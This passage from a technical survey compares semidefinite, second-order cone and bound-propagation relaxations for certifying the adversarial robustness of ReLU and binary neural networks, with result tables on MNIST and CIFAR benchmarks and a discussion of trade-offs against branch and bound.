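A first-order SDP usually bounds the margin for one wrong class, so an image from a dataset with 100 classes takes 99 SDPs. Boyer and colleagues combine them into one. They introduce a variable $\theta_j$ for each wrong class, require $\theta_j^2 = \theta_j$ and $\sum_j\theta_j = 1$, and maximize

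$$\sum_j \theta_j\,(y_j - y_{\text{right}}).$$

In the exact problem, exactly one $\theta_j$ is 1, so the maximum is the worst margin over all classes. The SDP must include the products of the $\theta_j$ with the last hidden layer, and these add one row per wrong class to only one of its matrices.

They also eliminate always-on neurons, which creates products of neurons in distant layers. To keep one matrix per pair of consecutive layers, they replace these products with upper and lower bounds. This makes the SDP smaller but looser.

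The tests ran on a 64-core machine and covered fully connected networks trained against PGD attacks. They used ten training images from each class. Each cell in the table gives the number of certified images out of those the network classified correctly, and the average time per image.

| Network, allowed change per pixel | One SDP for all classes | One SDP per class | One SDP per class, with 10% of the products |
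|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 layers of 100, 0.026 | 25 of 96, 98 min | 41 of 96, 9 min | 41 of 96, 62 min |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200, 0.015 | 71 of 100, 84 min | 56 of 100, 15 min | 56 of 100, 203 min |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 0.001 | 121 of 139, 35 min | 20 hours for one image | 26 hours for one image |

On the MNIST networks, adding 10% of the products made the SDPs 7 to 13 times slower without certifying any more images. On the network with layers of 200, the combined SDP could include 60% of the products and certified 15 more images. On the smaller MNIST network, it included all of them but took ten times as long as the simpler method and certified 16 fewer images, which Boyer and colleagues attribute partly to the looser bounds after pruning. The clear benefit is on CIFAR-100, although the network tested there classified only 139 of the 1,000 images correctly.

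Layer-by-layer matrices also make a large difference to running time at order 1. The original SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues, which uses one matrix for the whole network, took over 13 hours per image on the MNIST network with layers of 200 neurons.

### Cones of 2 by 2 matrices

Even at order 1, most of the time goes into keeping a large matrix positive semidefinite. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, drop this condition and keep it only for selected 2 by 2 blocks. If $\xi$, $\zeta$ and $\eta$ stand for $u_i^2$, $x_j^2$ and $u_ix_j$, the block condition is $\eta^2 \le \xi\zeta$. Constraints of this type define a second-order cone, and problems with such constraints are much easier to solve than SDPs. (The "second order" in this name has nothing to do with order 2 of the moment-SOS hierarchy.)

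They start from the LP with its triangle constraints and add a few products of variables, at most 32 per hidden layer in their tests. Four linear inequalities, called the McCormick inequalities, bound each product. Each one is itself a product of linear constraints, a limit on one variable times a limit on the other. The ReLU equation gives $x_j^2 = \sum_i W_{ji}u_ix_j$ (leaving out the bias), and the relaxation keeps the selected terms of this sum and replaces the rest with an interval. Adding more products never loosens the bound as long as the limits on the variables stay the same.

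The method is one stage in a cascade, which tries quick verifiers first and slow ones only where the quick ones fail. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) runs an LP on every image and passes the images it cannot certify to the first-order SDP. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues do this separately for each wrong class and add the cone relaxation between the LP and the SDP. The table shows their results on an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

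| Method | Certified images | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| LP | 12.31% | not reported |
| Cone relaxation | 52.31% | 0.31 min |
| First-order SDP | 86.15% | 329 min |
| Cascade by image: LP, then SDP | 86.15% | 168 min |
| Cascade by image: cone, then SDP | 86.15% | 92 min |
| Cascade by class: LP, cone, SDP | 86.15% | 71 min |
| The same, with some SDP constraints left out | 86.15% | 45 min |

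PGD attacks failed on 90% of images, and the SDP certifies all but a few of these. The cone relaxation is about 1,000 times faster than the SDP and certifies four times as many images as the LP, but it misses over a third of the images that the SDP certifies.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. They match 8, 34 and 56 out of 65 images, which would be a small sample. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues tested the same network at the same radius and report 42% for the LP and 88% for the SDP. Raghunathan and colleagues certified 3% of 1,000 images with the LP and 80% with the SDP, on a network of the same size trained the same way. The times are also uncertain, because Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues give about 35 minutes per wrong class in their text but list almost the same numbers in seconds in a table for a single image. The relative savings in time are the same in either unit.

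Those savings depend on how many images the LP can certify. On a second network of the same size, trained against an LP bound, the LP certified 82% of images, and the cascade of Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues cut the average time from 329 to 59 minutes. Leaving out some SDP constraints reduced it to 35 minutes. On one image, dropping the condition $x \ge v$ and a quadratic constraint changed the bounds by less than 0.03% and cut the time by roughly half or more.

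### Comparison with α-β-CROWN

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues also compared the cone relaxation with α-β-CROWN on convolutional networks trained for certified robustness. The MNIST network has about 4,800 hidden neurons and the CIFAR-10 network about 20,000. The cone relaxation certified more images than α-β-CROWN in 10 of 14 settings, the same number in 3 and fewer in 1. On average it took 43 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 40 for α-β-CROWN, and about 305 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 120.

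The accuracies differ by at most 2.7 percentage points, or 8 of 300 images. α-β-CROWN is a complete verifier and would eventually settle every image, so it failed on some only because the test limited it to 120 seconds per property, 10,000 open cases and a GPU with 12 GB of memory. More time or a larger GPU might reverse the ranking.

α-β-CROWN ran out of memory on two MNIST networks trained for input changes of up to 0.1 and tested at 0.15, because the larger box leaves more neurons undecided and therefore more open cases to store. The cone relaxation has a fixed size, so its time and memory use are predictable. It finished, but certified only 8% and 7.3% of images and was inconclusive on the rest, while 32% and 34% withstood the PGD attack.

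Networks without certified training are harder for all of these methods to verify. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with about 24,600 neurons, the cone relaxation certified 41% of images and the LP certified 2%, for an allowed input change of only 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255.

### SDP bounds inside bound propagation

SDPs can also improve the linear bounds used in bound propagation. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) does this for inputs that can change by a Euclidean distance of at most $\rho$. In this setting, bound propagation gives each neuron its own interval, which ignores that the inputs cannot all reach their limits together.

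Take $n$ inputs in a ball of radius $\rho$ around 0 and $n$ neurons $x_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_i)$, and bound the sum of the outputs. Each $u_i$ ranges over $[-\rho, \rho]$, so the upper lines give

$$\sum_i x_i \;\le\; \tfrac12\sum_i u_i + \tfrac12 n\rho.$$

Since $x_i - \tfrac12u_i = \tfrac12|u_i|$, and the sum of the $|u_i|$ is at most $\sqrt n\,\rho$ in the ball, $\tfrac12\sqrt n\,\rho$ can replace the constant $\tfrac12 n\rho$. For $n = 100$ and $\rho = 1$, the bound on the sum falls from 55 to 10, which is the exact maximum. The Shor relaxation captures this because the squared lengths of its vectors add up to at most $\rho^2$. The improved bound is still a linear function of the inputs, so bound propagation can pass it on to other layers with little extra computation.

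The paper proves that its method can be up to $\sqrt n$ times tighter than bound propagation for a network with one neuron and a ball centered at 0. It also reports better results than leading verifiers on several models, the largest with over 2 million parameters and 65,000 neurons. These results apply only to balls. If each input in the example varied independently in $[-\rho, \rho]$, the original lines would already be exact, so the gain wouldn't carry over to the boxes used in most of the tests described so far.

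### Binary networks

Binary networks come closest to a direct test of polynomial relaxations against exact verification. A binary neuron outputs $x = 1$ if its input $v$ is positive and $x = -1$ if it is negative, and its weights are $-1$, $0$ or $1$. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* starts from the encoding

$$x^2 = 1, \qquad xv \ge 0.$$

The first-order relaxation of this encoding can be worse than an LP. Suppose $v$ is a fixed positive number. The true output is 1, but the moments $\mathbb{E}[x] = 0$, $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 1$ and $\mathbb{E}[xv] = 0$ also satisfy both conditions. The paper proves that for every network with at least two hidden layers, the first-order bound is looser than the LP bound for some linear objective. It also proves that the order-2 bound is always at least as tight as the LP bound.

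Because order 2 is too large for its networks, the paper adds constraints at order 1 instead. It replaces $xv \ge 0$ with two constraints,

$$(x+1)\,v \ge 0, \qquad (x-1)\,v \ge 0.$$

In the example, the second condition gives the exact bound $\mathbb{E}[x] \ge 1$. With $s = (x+1)/2$, the two conditions are $\mathbb{E}[sv] \ge 0$ and $\mathbb{E}[(1-s)v] \le 0$. HR-2 obtained these from its order-2 matrices, so imposing them directly makes those matrices unnecessary for this purpose.

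The paper then adds two redundant constraints. Let $w$ be the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so that $v = w + b$, and let $N$ be the number of nonzero weights, so that $w$ lies between $-N$ and $N$. Then

$$(x+1)(N - w) \ge 0, \qquad (1-x)(N + w) \ge 0.$$

Each is a product of two linear inequalities. Adding the first of them to $(x-1)v \ge 0$ cancels the term $xw$ and leaves

$$(N+b)(x+1) - 2v \ge 0,$$

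which is one of the two constraints in the LP. The other constraint follows in the same way, so the strengthened first-order bound is never looser than the LP bound.

At order 1, the network's structure allows cliques that contain the first hidden layer and only one other variable. For a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 neurons, each moment matrix therefore has 502 rows. At order 2, the same cliques would give moment matrices with 126,253 rows.

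The paper compared the SDP with an LP and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), on two such MNIST networks with 100 images each. MILPs can describe binary neurons exactly because they are linear programs in which some variables must take whole-number values. Gurobi solves them by branch and bound with LP relaxations, and was limited to 600 seconds per image. The allowed changes are measured in brightness levels out of 255.

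| Network | Allowed change | Certified by LP | Certified by SDP | Certified by MILP | Time, SDP | Time, MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% of weights zero | 0.25 | 83 | 91 | 95 | 3.6 s | 0.04 s |
| | 0.5 | 31 | 60 | 94 | 6.7 s | 1.2 s |
| | 1 | 1 | 21 | 50 | 11 s | 252 s |
| | 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 38 s | 428 s |
| 19% of weights zero | 0.25 | 14 | 59 | 95 | 12 s | 2.2 s |
| | 0.5 | 0 | 23 | 63 | 42 s | 221 s |
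| | 0.75 | 0 | 9 | 19 | 139 s | 456 s |

The MILP solver certified more images in every row. It also found counterexamples, for instance on 20 images in the fourth row. The SDP can't find counterexamples by itself. It was faster only for larger changes, where the MILP solver's average time includes many timeouts. In one case, the SDP certified an image in 42 seconds and the MILP solver timed out. All of these changes are tiny. A change of 1.5 brightness levels equals 0.006 on the scale used for the ReLU networks above, which were tested with changes of 0.1.

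The SDP did better when the inputs varied within a ball, which linear constraints can't describe exactly. At the largest radius for each network, it certified 13 images on one network and 27 on the other, while the exact solver certified 6 and 23. The SDP was also 16 times faster on the first network and 8 times faster on the second.

On randomly generated dense networks, the strengthened relaxation gave much tighter bounds with similar computation. With 1,000 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 neurons, it took 37 minutes and gave a lower bound on the output of $-32.5$, compared with $-83.9$ for the plain first-order SDP and $-82.8$ for the LP. The improvement was far smaller when each neuron had only ten incoming connections. The paper's experiments did not include an order-2 relaxation.

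### Weighing one certificate against many cases

The order-2 relaxation has run on much smaller networks than its competitors.

| Method | Largest network | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Order 2 on pairs of layers (Newton and Papachristodoulou) | 8 layers of 8, apart from networks only two neurons wide | 64 |
| Order 1 with order-2 matrices for pairs of variables (HR-2, for Lipschitz constants) | 1 layer of 500 | 500 |
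| Order 1 on pairs of layers (Boyer and colleagues) | 9 layers of 200 | up to 1,800 |
| Strengthened order 1, binary networks | layers of 2,000 and 1,000, two connections per neuron | 3,000 |
| α-β-CROWN (in the tests of Maleki, Sadig and colleagues) | convolutional, CIFAR-10 | about 20,000 |
| Cone relaxation (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues) | convolutional, CIFAR-10 | about 24,600 |
| *SDP-CROWN* | over 2 million parameters | 65,000 |

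A verifier that can run on a large network may still prove little about it. For a small network with many undecided neurons that interact, a sum-of-squares identity can replace an exponential number of cases, and its size is known before the computation starts. The identity is also easier to check than a MILP result. MILP solvers can assign a neuron the wrong sign when its input is as close to zero as $-1.95\times10^{-14}$, and the paper on binary networks needed a safety margin of $10^{-7}$ when using Gurobi. The rounding errors in an SDP solution can be enclosed with interval arithmetic and subtracted from the bound.

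However, a relaxation of fixed order may be inconclusive, whereas branch and bound can keep splitting the problem. Branch and bound can also stop early on easy problems, while the order-2 SDP takes about as long for an easy image as for a hard one. The first-order relaxation with well-chosen products also has some of the second order's advantage.

A verifier can combine the two approaches by using the stronger relaxation to bound each case. Boyer and colleagues and the paper on binary networks both propose this for first-order SDPs, and Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio published a method of this type in 2023. The SDPs also shrink as the search goes deeper, because more neurons are fixed.

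A slower bound shortens the total running time only if it removes enough cases, though. If it takes $r$ times as long to compute, the search must be about $\log_2 r$ levels shallower to finish in the same time. In Newton and Papachristodoulou's test on a ReLU network with 40 neurons, the order-2 relaxation took about 34,000 times as long as DeepPoly, a simple form of bound propagation. At that ratio, order 2 would have to make the search about 15 levels shallower, in a network where no branch can be deeper than 40.
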